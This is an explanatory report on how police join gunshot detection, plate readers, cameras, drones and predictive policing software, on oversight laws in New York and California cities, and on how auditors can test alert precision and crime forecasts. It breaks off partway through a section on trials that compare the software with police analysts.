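# Overseeing police surveillance that joins AI analytics, drones and sensor networks

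## How police sensors, software and drones are joined

Police surveillance networks link cameras, license plate readers, gunshot microphones, crime databases and drones through shared software. An alert from one device can then open a camera feed, start a database search or send an aircraft. Departments often run dozens of unconnected data sources, each with its own login, and several companies now sell software that puts them all on one map. Joining them this way is called fusion. It makes a system harder for council members, auditors and residents to judge, because a mistake in one part can set off actions in the others, and a tool that seemed modest when the council approved it can do much more once the department connects it to the rest.

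### The parts

Predictive policing software uses past data to forecast crime. Place-based systems forecast where crime will happen, and person-based systems forecast who will be involved. The National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024), the record of a two-day workshop, covers both. Forecasts can also influence where departments put cameras and plate readers. *Real-Time Crime Centers*, a guide from CJTTEC, a technology-testing center funded by the US Justice Department, suggests using maps of high-crime areas to choose the locations.

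A real-time crime center is a police unit that watches live feeds, searches databases and passes information to officers during incidents. New York City came up with the idea in 2005. The crime centers' national association estimates that the United States now has more than 300, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, puts the number above 150. The association's smallest model for a center has one or two staff who work on certain days of the week, and its largest has 24 line staff, 16 specialists and nine supervisors and managers. Some centers only help with calls already in progress, and others also watch cameras for crimes that nobody has reported. *Implementation Toolkit for Real-Time Crime Centers* (Elliott, Land and colleagues, 2025) advises new centers that the first approach is easier to start with. States created separate "fusion centers" after the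 September 2001 attacks to share intelligence on terrorism and other major threats.

A plate reader is a camera with software that records the plate, time and place of passing vehicles. Some are fixed in place and others are mounted on patrol cars. Many also record the type of vehicle and related details, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Automated License Plate Readers*, so police can look for a car without knowing its plate. Together, stored scans form a travel history. If a car's scans cluster around one address, an analyst may infer that the driver visits it often. Reports of misuse have led to closer scrutiny of plate readers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use of Automated License Plate* (2026).

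Video analytics software lets police search footage for red trucks within a given hour, for example, and see only the clips that contain one. Some products also flag objects, such as a gun, in live video. Facial recognition, or face matching, compares faces in video with a set of known faces, such as those in jail photographs. Police in Cobb County, Georgia, bar it from their crime center because residents worried about false matches.

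Gunshot detection systems use networked microphones and software to report the location of suspected gunfire. One such system, SoundThinking's ShotSpotter, operates in more than 180 cities, according to the company's *ShotSpotter Frequently Asked Questions*.

A first-responder drone is a police drone that launches in response to a call or an alert, often from a rooftop dock, and usually arrives before officers do. Agencies call this practice "drone as first responder" (DFR). The label has no fixed legal meaning. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace, describes it as "a concept, not a special set of flight regulations" in *Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2025).

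### One incident, step by step

This example is invented, but it uses timings reported by police departments and their suppliers. Late on a Friday night, someone fires four shots in a parking lot in a city that owns all of this equipment.

ShotSpotter uses 20 to 25 microphones per square mile, according to the City of San Francisco (2021). They run continuously and overwrite their recordings within hours or days. When a sudden bang triggers the system, it sends a clip for review that runs from two seconds before the bang to four seconds after it, according to the Illinois Criminal Justice Information Authority's *Police Technology*. Sound travels roughly 1,100 feet per second, so a microphone 1,100 feet farther from the gun picks up the shot about a second later. The delay between any two microphones places the gun somewhere on a curve, and the curves from several pairs cross at the gun's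 location. Software calculates that location, then classifies the sound as likely gunfire or as something else, such as fireworks or a backfiring car.

The first person to make a decision is a reviewer who works for SoundThinking, not the police. The reviewer listens to the clip, confirms or rejects it, and can add that the weapon was fully automatic or that there was more than one shooter. SoundThinking says it takes less than 60 seconds to get from shot to alert. It is hard to tell from outside how much protection the reviewer gives. The company issued 291,726 alerts in 2021, and its reviewers agreed with the software more than 90 percent of the time, according to a news summary from the National Criminal Justice Association (NCJA). That could mean the software is usually right, or that people with seconds to decide tend to go along with it. Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic voice scientist,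 warned in the same coverage that great pressure makes mistakes more likely.

The alert reaches dispatchers, commanders, the crime center and patrol officers at the same time, so officers may already be driving to the scene before anyone at the crime center has looked at a screen. A pin appears on the analyst's map, and Fusus, an Axon program, can turn on every camera within a preset distance of it. The analyst decides which feeds to watch and how far to rewind, and sees a dark pickup leave the lot seconds after the shots. She then searches the plate readers by description, a use that SoundThinking's *ShotSpotter and PlateRanger Drone Integration* promotes for vehicles that a drone has filmed at a scene. The search returns three dark pickups. She picks the one whose route fits best, which is a reasonable guess but could be wrong.

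(The joined screen is not always the quick way to do this. At the Modesto, California, crime center the software added six seconds every time staff moved a camera, and those who knew the camera locations found it faster to switch between the separate systems by hand.)

In Omaha, Nebraska, a gunshot alert appears on the drone unit's dashboard, and a pilot can launch a drone in about 20 seconds. The drone climbs to 200 feet, flies itself to the spot and typically sends video within 90 seconds, according to the chief pilot in SoundThinking's *ShotSpotter and Drones as First Responder*. Other systems launch the drone automatically, without a pilot's decision. SoundThinking (2025) advertises one in which the drone often arrives one to three minutes after an alert, and the drone maker Skydio offers a similar trigger. Police in Pueblo, Colorado, expect automatic launches once their system is fully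 working, according to SoundThinking's *How Pueblo PD Uses ShotSpotter and BRINC Drone Integration*. DroneDJ (2026) reported that authorities in Montevideo, Uruguay, are connecting the city's gunshot detection network directly to automated drones.

A council that approves "drones for gunshot alerts" could be approving either arrangement. If drones launch automatically, every false alert that the reviewer misses sends a drone over somebody's home.

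Officers reach the lot, look for casings and victims, and decide whether to stop the pickup. They have a map pin, a plate number and live video, but may not have been told about the other two pickups.

| Step | Who or what acts | Record left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the bang | Software | Audio clip, time, location |
| Confirming gunfire | Reviewer at the company | Decision to alert or dismiss, any notes |
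| Sending the alert | Software | Entry in the dispatch system, phone alerts |
| Opening cameras | Software opens them, analyst chooses what to watch | Saved video |
| Searching plates | Analyst | Search log: who, when, stated reason |
| Launching the drone | Pilot in Omaha, software in automatic set-ups | Flight path, camera activity, video |
| Stopping the pickup | Officers | Body-camera video, stop or arrest report |

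These records are kept in different places. SoundThinking holds the reviewer's decision, the plate-reader company may hold the search log, and Omaha's drone footage uploads automatically to the department's account with Axon. An auditor tracing one incident from start to finish may have to request records from several companies as well as the police.

### Who sells the parts

CJTTEC lists Flock Safety, Axon and Genetec among the most widely used suppliers of software that joins these systems. Flock sells plate readers, gunshot detection and drones, and its FlockOS platform combines video, plate scans and dispatch data. The company estimates that more than 3,000 agencies use FlockOS. Axon, known for the Taser, sells Fusus, which combines video from public and private cameras with dispatch data, floor plans and gunshot alerts. It also sells evidence storage and a drone platform. Genetec's Citigraf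 combines video, plate-reader data, gunshot alerts and dispatch data from across city departments.

SoundThinking, which began with the ShotSpotter microphones, also sells PlateRanger, which reads license plates; CrimeTracer, which searches more than a billion police records; and ResourceRouter, which automates patrol planning. Skydio and BRINC make drones that accept ShotSpotter alerts.

All three integration platforms accept data from other companies' devices, but CJTTEC notes that agencies with a single supplier typically see fewer delays. This gives departments a practical reason to keep buying from the company they already use. For oversight, this means a new capability can arrive as a software update under an existing contract. Flock, for example, has already added plate reading from drones, which takes very little additional software, according to EFF.

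### How fast first-responder drones have spread

Pilots are expected to see and avoid other aircraft under aviation rules, which a police pilot at a desk across town cannot do. Police therefore need an FAA waiver to fly drones beyond visual line of sight. An FAA representative told EFF that the agency granted 976 waivers for first-responder drones between 2018, when the first program began, and April 2025. The FAA then introduced a faster process, in which agencies apply by email and work from ready-made checklists. DroneXL (2026) found that the FAA cleared some of the first applicants within two or three days. In the ten months to February 2026, the FAA issued more waivers than in the previous seven years combined, and more than 1,000 public safety agencies held one of the new waivers.

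The two counts measure slightly different things, because the new waiver covers many kinds of public safety flying and is held by fire departments as well as police. Some waiver holders have not launched any drones. The FAA's public list of the new waivers has 1,600 entries, with some agencies listed more than once. Axon, which sells drones, estimates that a first-responder drone takes off somewhere in the United States about every 30 seconds, or nearly 2,900 times a day.

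Nobody can check that estimate against federal records. During the 48 months a waiver lasts, its holder must report accidents and incidents to the FAA but need not send regular flight reports. The FAA regulates air safety, while cities and states are responsible for rules on what the cameras record. The FAA's standard waiver is based on one pilot per drone, but Omaha has special permission for one pilot to fly up to four.

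Part 108, a general rule for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight, has a legal deadline of December 7, 2026, and federal officials were still reviewing the final text as of December 3 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Until the rule takes effect, agencies will keep using waivers.

### The case police make

Police want these systems for speed, for help in solving cases, and for the safety of officers who would otherwise arrive knowing little. *Real-time crime centers are transforming policing* (2026), by the Police Executive Research Forum (PERF), an organization for police leaders, describes a February 2024 arrest in Scottsdale, Arizona. Rich Slavin, the city's deputy police chief, recounted it on July 29, 2026, at a PERF meeting of about 35 officials from departments with established crime centers. A man had stabbed one woman in Phoenix and another in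 nearby Surprise, then fled in a stolen vehicle. After Scottsdale's crime center received a broadcast about the attacks, plate readers detected the vehicle entering the city, staff turned traffic cameras to find it, and officers located it in a mall parking lot. The center then used the mall's cameras and a drone to guide officers to the man. After the arrest, they learned that he was also wanted for a killing in a Manhattan hotel.

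This case is a strong example of fusion, because the plate readers alone would have led police only to a parked car, and without them police would not have known where to fly the drone. People also made the important choices. The search began with a report of real crimes and a known vehicle, whereas the invented Friday-night case began with a noise.

Other officials at the meeting also gave examples. An Atlanta officer used a phone app tied to the crime center to find a missing 74-year-old with dementia. Las Vegas police said gunshot detection run through their crime center had cut response times to shootings from six minutes to two. In Oceanside, California, police say a drone pilot program halved response times to top-priority calls, according to Police1's *Calif. police announce expansion of DFR system* (2026).

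Such accounts don't show how often the technology fails. PERF's published summary of the meeting gives no count of the times plate readers followed the wrong car or alerts led nowhere, and the officials there concluded that agencies have many anecdotes but find the effect on crime difficult to evaluate rigorously. DroneXL reports an average drone response of 97 seconds for the police department in Chula Vista, California, which pioneered these flights, but that average covers only the calls the drone reaches first. EFF cites an analysis by the magazine *Government Technology* in which Chula Vista's drones were often sent to low-risk calls about unhoused people, mental health or loud music.

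### Precision, missed events and base rates

An auditor needs three numbers to judge an alert system. One is precision, the share of alerts that turn out to be right. Suppose the microphones send police 100 alerts in a month, and officers go to all of them and find casings, a victim or a witness at 13. That puts precision at 13 percent, about what New York City's comptroller found for one month of that city's gunshot alerts. This is a minimum, because some of the 87 unconfirmed alerts may have been real shots that left no trace.

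Missed events do not appear in a list of alerts, so the auditor has to look for them in emergency calls and hospital records. If the auditor finds two more shootings there, the system caught 13 of 15.

The base rate is the share of everything checked that is the thing being sought. Suppose the microphones picked up 1,000 bangs that month, only 15 of them were gunfire, a base rate of 1.5 percent, and all 87 unconfirmed alerts were false. The system would have wrongly flagged 87 of the 985 harmless noises, fewer than one in ten. Most of its alerts would still have been wrong, because harmless bangs outnumbered shots by about 66 to one.

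In a district where 150 of every 1,000 bangs are gunfire, the same equipment with the same error rates flags 130 real shootings and about 75 harmless noises. Its precision rises to 63 percent because the base rate, the share of bangs that are gunfire, is higher. A precision figure from one city is therefore a poor guide to precision in another until someone compares their base rates.

SoundThinking advertises 97 percent accuracy for 2019 to 2021, with a false positive rate below 0.5 percent, but it counts only the false positives that customers reported. If the police in the example told the company about one mistake, the other 86 unconfirmed alerts would count as correct. The 97 percent in a brochure and the 13 percent in an audit may therefore be the same performance counted in two ways.

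### Who audits the police

Inspectors general are watchdogs inside government who can usually demand records from the departments they examine. Chicago's inspector general found that fewer than 10 percent of ShotSpotter alerts led to evidence of a gun crime, according to EFF's *Gunshot Detection*. City auditors and comptrollers tend to start with spending and contracts, checking whether the city got what it paid for and whether the department followed its own rules. In California, panels of residents called civil grand juries investigate local government and publish reports that officials must answer.

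Academics are better placed to measure results, for instance by comparing cases that had a crime center's help with similar cases that did not, but they usually depend on the police for data. Companies also point to outside reviews. SoundThinking cites a privacy audit by New York University's Policing Project, which judged the risk of its microphones picking up conversations to be extremely limited.

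Journalists and advocacy groups can compel answers only through public-records law, but they can move quickly. EFF obtained the FAA's list of new waiver holders through a records request. *Police Drone Data Reveals Lack of Transparency, Privacy Concerns* (Bultman, 2026) found vague entries and missing data in San Francisco police flight records while the city's Police Commission was developing a more permissive drone policy. Chula Vista publishes a map and a record of every mission, more than 25,000 so far, so residents can look up a flight themselves.

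## Deciding on a system before it is bought

A council has the most power over a surveillance system before anyone signs the contract, when it can still refuse, pick another supplier or attach conditions. Once a department has trained its officers, mounted the cameras and moved its records onto a company's platform, every change costs money and disrupts police work.

### The order of the decision

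Before deciding on a system, a council first needs a list of what it can do and what it will connect to. A list of products isn't enough, because joining them adds abilities that no single product has. In March 2026 the police chief and city manager of Berkeley, California, asked the council for drones, fixed cameras, investigative software and a renewal of 52 plate readers, all from Flock Safety. Their proposal, the City of Berkeley's *Public Safety Technology* (2026), also described how the parts would work together. When a 911 call came in, an analyst could use one screen to send a drone, open nearby cameras and plate readers, check private cameras and look up a vehicle or suspect.

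Next the department drafts a use policy, which sets out what a tool can do, when officers may use it and who may see its data. Residents need the full draft and enough time to comment on it. Then elected officials vote. A council can approve the policy without paying for the equipment, since these are separate decisions.

Conditions and a review date come last, and a hurried council can easily leave them out. If permission expires after a year, the department must present results to keep the system, instead of critics having to gather the votes to end it.

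Few cities take all of these steps, and the law in each place decides which ones are compulsory.

### New York: notice without a vote

New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires police to publish a proposed use policy at least 90 days before they use a new surveillance technology. The public then has 45 days to comment, and the police commissioner has another 45 to consider the comments and publish the final version. The act gives the city council no vote. If police improve an existing tool or find a new use for it, they need only add an addendum to the old policy, with no comment period. The inspector general for the police, in the city's Department of Investigation, must audit the policies every year.

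Although police had largely complied with the POST Act, the first audit could not do what the law asked because many of the department's policies lacked specific rules to check its conduct against. The New York City Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD's Response to the POST Act* (2022) reviewed all 36 policies and found that they repeated much of the same general wording. Many did not name the agencies that could receive the data or clearly limit how long police could keep it.

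The inspector general also objected to grouping, which means putting several tools under one policy. The clearest case was Digidog, a four-legged robot that weighs about 70 pounds and carries several cameras. Police leased one in 2021 and retired it after a public backlash, then bought two of a more advanced model in 2023. They published no new policy or addendum, because a 2021 policy on "situational awareness cameras" already mentioned the robot. According to the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024), the new robots could also map their surroundings in 3D, analyze chemicals in the air, measure temperatures and move objects. New Yorkers got no formal notice of those abilities or chance to comment on them.

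Police officials told the council in December 2023 that one technology can come in many forms, and that the act does not require a separate policy and comment period for each piece of hardware. The inspector general agreed in part, saying that a new device needs no policy of its own if an existing one covers everything it can do. The office also accepted addenda for four other tools from 2023, including a security robot and a launcher that attaches GPS trackers to moving cars, although it found the underlying policies incomplete.

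The city had sent Digidog out only five times by May 2024, including once for the fire department after a parking garage collapsed, so it had done little surveillance. The reasoning was the larger problem, because a department could use it to cover almost any new device with a camera under an old camera policy.

Police had rejected 14 of the 15 recommendations in the 2022 report, and in April 2025 the council wrote several of them into law. Under the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 56* (2025), police need separate policies for tools that "differ in function". The law's examples include remote-controlled aerial cameras, cameras on autonomous robots, fixed cameras and cameras with facial recognition. Each policy must name every outside body with access to the data and, with an exception for safety and active investigations, the product and its maker. It must also cover any unequal effects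 of the tool itself on protected groups. Police had 270 days, until early February 2026, to bring old policies up to this standard.

Two companion laws require audits of facial recognition twice a year and let the Department of Investigation demand an itemized list of police surveillance tools, according to the New York City Council's *City Council Passes Expanded POST Act Legislative Package* (2025).

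Police may still be able to fuse systems without public comment. Local Law 56 exempts routine software updates unless they materially change what a tool can do, and it still lets departments disclose improvements through an addendum. A department that linked its plate readers to its drones could call the link an improvement to both and disclose it in an addendum, on which residents have no right to comment.

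### California: a vote on drones

California's Assembly Bill 481, passed in 2021, classes drones as military equipment. An elected governing body, such as a city council, must approve by ordinance a use policy that lists the purposes and authorized uses of each type of equipment. The governing body must also find that no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe. Police must come back for approval before they use the equipment for a new purpose or in a new way. The CalMatters news article *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* (2026) describes how hearings on these policies, once routine, have turned into heated fights over drones in cities such as Santa Ana and Stockton.

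Departments must also report on the equipment every year, which gives residents facts they would otherwise have to request one agency at a time. The San Diego newsroom inewsource used the reports to count the drones in its county. The sheriff's office had 71 in 2024, San Diego police had 43 and Chula Vista police had 36. The reporters also found that Oceanside police had spent about $235,000 in grant money on a single drone in 2023, hoping the whole region would use it to watch large events. The department has not used the drone regularly or lent it to anyone, and the police chief told the reporters that it "really hasn't been worth it."

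AB 481 does not cover ordinary cameras, license plate readers or gunshot-detection microphones. If police connect a drone to any of these, state law gives the council a vote on the drone but not on the alerts that launch it.

A dispute in San Francisco concerns what counts as approval of police drone use. In 2024 the Board of Supervisors, the city's elected council, approved drones for vehicle pursuits, active criminal investigations and a list of other uses. Police then reported about 1,122 deployments in 2025, some of them for patrol. In mid-2026 the supervisors accepted that yearly report in a resolution that authorized the drones' "continued use". In its *Vote No on DGO 10.12 to Instead Create a Working Group* (2026), the San Francisco Public Defender's Office, with the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California, EFF and other groups, argued that patrol was never on the approved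 list, that only an ordinance can add it, and that the board cannot approve flights after they have happened. This is an advocate's reading of the law, but council members who vote to accept a yearly report should check whether they are also approving everything it describes.

### Berkeley's review of first-responder drones

Some cities have surveillance ordinances of their own, which cover far more than drones. In Berkeley, police must submit a report on any new surveillance technology, or any material change to an existing one, along with a use policy for the council to approve. The Police Accountability Board, a civilian body independent of the department, reviews the proposals and advises the council. Drones fall under both this ordinance and a local version of AB 481.

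The board asked the Criminal Law & Justice Center at the University of California, Berkeley, to examine the drone proposal. In *Drone as First Responder Policy Review & Recommendations*, Maftah (2026) found parts of the draft policy stricter than those of other cities. The draft limited drones to 13 emergency uses, required police to delete footage without value as evidence within 60 days, and required them to publish a record of each flight within 14 days. But it contained no measure of success, no ban on recording sound and no limits on the supplier's access to data. The cost figures left out cellular connections, video storage and replacement drones. Maftah advised the city to reject the plan or, failing that, to allow a trial for violent crime, fires and searches only, which would end automatically after 12 months. The council would set the standards for success by ordinance before the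 trial began.

Maftah's evidence that drones don't help solve crimes was much weaker. It compared the yearly change in the share of crimes that San Francisco police solved before and after drones arrived. For robbery, assault and burglary, where police flew often, the average gain went from 3.3 percentage points to 3.9. For rape, arson and larceny, where they flew little or not at all, it went from 1.2 to 7.1. Nearly all of that jump came from arson, where the share solved rose from 9.2 to 27.1 percent. Without arson, the average gain for the other two crimes fell from about 2.6 points to 1.7, so the crimes with many flights did better. Maftah warned that the comparison could not show cause, and it doesn't settle whether drones help solve crimes.

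In a draft letter to the council, included in its *Regular Meeting Agenda Packet* (2026), the Berkeley Police Accountability Board said police had not shown a need for drones, because the case for "no reasonable alternative" rested mostly on description. It asked for Berkeley's own figures on how often each type of call had needed a view from the air, how long officers had waited for another agency's aircraft, how quickly police responded and how often officers got hurt. Without those figures from before the drones arrive, nobody can work out later what the drones changed.

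The sharpest disagreement was over buying everything from one company. Police and the city manager argued that a single platform would give Berkeley one set of access logs and one audit trail. They had also negotiated terms that went beyond Flock's standard contract, including that the city would own its data and Flock would pay penalties for breaches. The board accepted that a single system is easier to run, but said that an outage, a price rise or a security failure would then affect several police functions at once, and that the city would lose bargaining power as leaving Flock became harder. A single audit trail makes an auditor's job easier, provided the city can get the full log without the company's help.

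Flock also offered 10 percent off the new products, more than $100,000 in total, if the city signed by the end of March. Berkeley had not invited its own bids. It planned to rely on a contract that Flock had won from another public body, the Region 4 Education Service Center, under the title "Weapons and Threat Detection Equipment, Services, and Other Solutions", according to the City of Berkeley (2026). Such cooperative contracts are legal and common, and staff said that Flock's prices matched or beat the listed ones, but the companies that bid were not responding to Berkeley's needs.

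The council let the deadline pass. It declined to sign the combined agreement on May 7, after 156 people had spoken, according to the Berkeley City Council's *Annotated Agenda* (2026). It voted eight to one to approve an amended drone policy, which bars police from sending drones to violence at a mass gathering unless they have probable cause to suspect a felony and someone is still at risk of being seriously hurt. It voted five to four to extend the plate readers for 12 months at up to $200,000, and ordered a review of their effectiveness and compliance at least 30 days before the extension ends. It also told staff to quantify the need for drones and to seek bids for each component and for integrating them.

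Supporters of the full package thought the delay had drawbacks. Councilmember Rashi Kesarwani said that violent criminals escaping because police lacked the technology weighed on her conscience as much as a possible data breach, and Shoshana O'Keefe doubted that more meetings would win over people who opposed any such system. Mayor Adena Ishii voted against even the plate readers because she did not trust Flock. Brent Blackaby, who wrote the motion, said the plate readers had contributed to 83 arrests but wanted more time to build public trust, according to The Berkeley Scanner's *Berkeley extends Flock camera contract; drones postponed* (2026). The Berkeley Scanner's *Berkeley police hope to seek bids soon for drones, cameras* (2026) reported that the city then prepared a request for bids in six parts, which it could award "separately or in combination".

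| | New York's POST Act | California's AB 481 | Berkeley's surveillance ordinance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools covered | Nearly all police surveillance technology | Drones and other listed military equipment | New surveillance technology and material changes to old |
| Step before use | 90 days' notice, 45 days for comment | Published policy and public hearing | Report, use policy and review by the police board |
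| Who can refuse | Only the police | Elected governing body | City council |
| Check afterwards | Yearly audit by the inspector general | Yearly report by the police | Reports to the council |

### Ways around the vote

Councils do much of their questioning when a department asks for money, so they may not question equipment the city gets for free. San Francisco police accepted a $9.4 million donation in June 2025 to expand their drone program and add 10 launch sites, according to Axios' *How San Francisco police use AI-powered drones*. Los Angeles had a $2.1 million donation in 2026. In California, AB 481 partly closes this gap by requiring police to get approval before they accept donated military equipment or money for it. But a council asked to accept a gift may still debate the donor's generosity instead of the flights. The city also has to pay for staff, storage and replacement aircraft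 when the gift runs out.

Free trials raise the same difficulty. They need no budget, and by the end of one, officers have learned the system and dispatchers have come to expect it. Skydio offered Minneapolis 75 free days of first-responder drones, based at a fire station on the city's north side. The council did vote on that trial, and it failed on a 6–6 tie in July 2026, according to sUAS News' *'Eyes in the sky'* (2026). Residents had submitted 165 pages of comments, most hostile. Many cited Skydio's sales to the Israeli military and its contracts with US immigration authorities, and others feared mission creep, the use of a system for purposes the city had not approved. Todd Barnette, the city's community safety commissioner, replied that the council had thrown away a chance to base its policies on local evidence.

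Barnette had a point, but a trial produces such evidence only if somebody decides beforehand what to measure and what result would end the trial. Los Angeles police flew first-responder drones as a pilot program from July 2025 to August 13, 2026, and made the unit permanent on the day the pilot ended. In its announcement, *Drone as First Responder*, the department says the pilot met its objectives and had "a positive impact on public safety". The announcement links to a dashboard of flights but gives no target that the pilot had to reach.

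A city may have no control over a surveillance system that runs on private cameras. Project NOLA, a nonprofit in New Orleans, runs a large network of cameras on homes and businesses. In May 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that the network's software had been scanning faces in live video against a list of wanted people and sending alerts to officers' phones. A 2022 city ordinance allowed police to use facial recognition only to look for particular suspects in serious cases, not to scan everyone who walked past. The council had written its rules for searches by police, but the scanning happened on equipment that police did not own. The police superintendent had paused the alerts in April 2025 while the department checked whether they were lawful.

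Berkeley's proposal for private cameras shows how a city can set rules for such a network. Owners would opt in and could withdraw at any time. Police would visit each site, put up signs and publish the list of cameras. The policy would ban facial recognition and require every viewing to be logged. However, the council sent the plan back to a committee for more work.

### San Francisco's Proposition E

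San Francisco's surveillance ordinance once required the Board of Supervisors to approve a policy before police used a new tool. Voters loosened that rule in March 2024 by passing Proposition E. Police may now use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before they send the supervisors a policy, and may keep using it after that unless the supervisors reject the policy. The measure also exempted drones from the ordinance, and police began flying them after the vote.

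Mayor London Breed, who put the measure on the ballot, and her allies argued that paperwork and slow approvals kept officers off the streets and denied a short-staffed department tools that other cities already had. Their argument deserves weight because a year-long review can harm victims of crime, and Berkeley police counted 23 public meetings over three years on their technology before the council voted. But the new sequence lets a department build its operations around a tool before anyone outside has examined it, and the supervisors then have to take the tool away instead of declining to approve it.

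Proposition E also left a dispute about the powers of the Police Commission, the civilian body that sets department policy. The measure limits the city's ability to add restrictions on police technology without the supervisors' approval. On a strict reading, the commission can do little more than accept the drone rules that police propose. But Proposition E also requires police to use technology only for legitimate purposes and without impinging on privacy, civil liberties or constitutional rights. The San Francisco Public Defender's Office and its allies argue that someone has to turn these requirements into working limits, and that the commission has the power and the duty to do so. They concede that some protections may need the supervisors' consent, which they urged the commission to seek. In October 2026, the commission advanced a new drone order by five votes to one, leaving the final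 decision to the supervisors (Solinsky Duryea, 2026, *Police commission advances new SFPD drone policy, despite protest*).

### Questions to answer in writing before the vote

Several of these questions come from the Berkeley board's letter and Maftah's review. The department should answer them, with the supplier's help if needed, and the council should publish the answers before the hearing.

- What can each part of the system do, and what will it connect to on the first day? Which features or connections could the department or supplier switch on later without a new vote?
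- Which alerts can open a camera, start a search or launch a drone, and does a person decide each time?
- How often in the past year did police need this tool, by type of call, and what did they do without it?
- Which alternatives did staff compare, including cheaper ones and other suppliers?
- What precision has the system achieved in other cities, who counted the mistakes, and how do the base rates there compare with ours?
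- Which uses does the policy allow and which does it forbid, especially over protests and private homes? Who can approve an exception?
- How long will police keep data that is not evidence, and why that long?
- Who outside the department can see the data, including the supplier, and what must the supplier do when another agency demands it?
- Who holds the search logs, flight records and alert records, and can an auditor get complete copies without the supplier's consent?
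- What will the system cost over its whole life, including staff, storage and replacements? Who pays when the grant, gift or discount ends?
- What were response times, solved cases and officer injuries before the system arrived? What result after 12 months would count as failure, and who outside the department will measure it?
- On what date does permission expire? If the council lets it lapse, what will it cost to leave, and who deletes the data?
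- What penalty does the supplier pay for a breach, and can the city end the contract because of one?

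## Testing predictions of where crime will happen and who will commit it

Inspectors general, academics and journalists have examined predictive policing software for more than a decade, so it has had more outside testing than most police technology. Police have since shut down most of the programs these reviewers studied. Auditors can still learn from those programs' records how to test a forecast, and how a department can use forecasts for years without keeping the information needed to test them.

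### How the software makes a prediction

Place-based systems divide a city into small squares and rank them by risk. The best documented is PredPol, which its makers renamed Geolitica in 2021. Its method comes from earthquake science, where one tremor raises the chance of another nearby. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, give the expected rate of crime in square *n* at time *t* as:

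λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μₙ is the square's background rate, which the software estimates from the past year of crime reports. The sum runs over earlier crimes in the square, at times tᵢ. Each earlier crime triggers θ more on average, and ω sets how fast that effect fades.

Suppose a block has a background rate of one burglary every 100 days, or 0.01 a day, and each burglary triggers 0.2 more on average, an effect that fades by about a tenth each day. The rate triples to 0.03 just after a burglary and drops to about 0.02 a week later. Even at the peak, the chance of a burglary that day is only 3 percent, so a well-founded forecast of a burglary there would still be wrong 97 times out of 100.

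Person-based systems score individuals rather than places. Operation LASER, which Los Angeles police began in 2011, combined zones drawn around clusters of gun crime with a list of "chronic offenders". Under the original rules, gang membership, being on parole or probation, a previous arrest with a handgun, and a violent crime on someone's record each added five points to their score. Every "quality police contact" in the past two years added one more. Each police area was supposed to list its 12 highest scorers, according to the *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General.

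Chicago's Strategic Subject List came from a statistical model built at the Illinois Institute of Technology. The first version, in 2013, identified people who had been arrested with someone who was later killed, or with a co-arrestee of that person. Later versions used factors such as age at latest arrest, past shootings and arrests for violence to estimate the chance that someone would shoot or be shot within 18 months. Everyone arrested in the previous four years got a score, 399,412 people by July 2018, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). Shooting victims whom police had never arrested did not get a score.

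### Matching forecasts to crimes

An auditor needs the forecasts as they stood before each shift and a rule for what counts as a hit, such as the right type of crime occurring in the forecast square during the shift. The auditor can then calculate the share of forecasts that were hits and the share of reported crimes that were forecast. Neither figure means much without a baseline, such as the results from squares picked at random or from a plain map of recent crimes.

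The auditor also has to know where officers went. If a patrol car sits in a square the software flagged and no crime occurs, the forecast may have been wrong or the patrol may have prevented a crime. A silent test avoids this problem because patrol officers don't see the software's forecasts.

Plainfield, New Jersey, accidentally ran something close to a silent test of Geolitica's crime forecasts. It paid $20,500 for the first year but, according to its officials, never used the forecasts to direct patrols. Reporters asked 38 police departments for patrol records, and only Plainfield supplied enough to work with. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*, published in 2023, compared the Plainfield forecasts from February 25 to December 18, 2018, with crime reports. The reporters removed 129 forecasts for squares that officers had happened to visit, which left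 23,631.

| Crime forecast | Forecasts | Precision | Reported crimes | Crimes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery or aggravated assault | 5,722 | 0.6% | 139 | 20 |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 0.1% | 116 | 8 |
| All types forecast | 23,631 | Under 0.5% | 336 | 34 |

The Markup's method favored Geolitica by widening each square from about 500 feet to 600 in case an address was slightly off. The test could count only reported crimes, and fewer than half of crimes are reported, but even with twice as many hits, fewer than 1 percent of predictions would have been correct. Geolitica did not respond to the findings.

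The reporters judged the software only slightly better than throwing darts at a map, but published no figure for random guessing. A rough estimate can start from Plainfield's area of about six square miles, or some 465 squares 600 feet on a side. If the 139 robberies and assaults had fallen evenly across the city and the 297 days, 5,722 randomly placed forecasts, each lasting a shift of 11 and a quarter hours, would have matched about three times. Geolitica's forecasts matched 32 times. For burglary, random forecasts would have matched about four times, and Geolitica's matched eight. The software did find places with more violence than average, and its precision was very low largely because the crimes were rare. Plainfield was getting about 80 forecasts a day for types of crime that residents reported about once a day.

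Predictions can easily beat random guesses because crime clusters in certain places. The Markup cites a Seattle study in which half of reported crimes happened on 4.5 percent of the city's blocks. The harder test is to compare the predictions with a map of last year's crimes, which costs almost nothing to make, but the reporters did not run that comparison. Ana Lalley, the police chief in Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a 2019 thesis that officers there thought their own knowledge produced similar predictions. When her department complained, the company warned that its software might not work well in places with little crime.

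### Software against crime analysts

The best evidence for predictive policing is the trial by Mohler and colleagues, which compared the software with the police analysts it might replace. In Los Angeles and in Kent, England, the software and an analyst each picked 20 squares per 12-hour shift, and the researchers counted how many crimes fell inside each set. The silent tests covered 58 days in Kent and, in the Southwest division of Los Angeles, the 117 days for each method when officers were not following that method's map. The researchers later tested a simple map of the previous seven days' crimes the same way.

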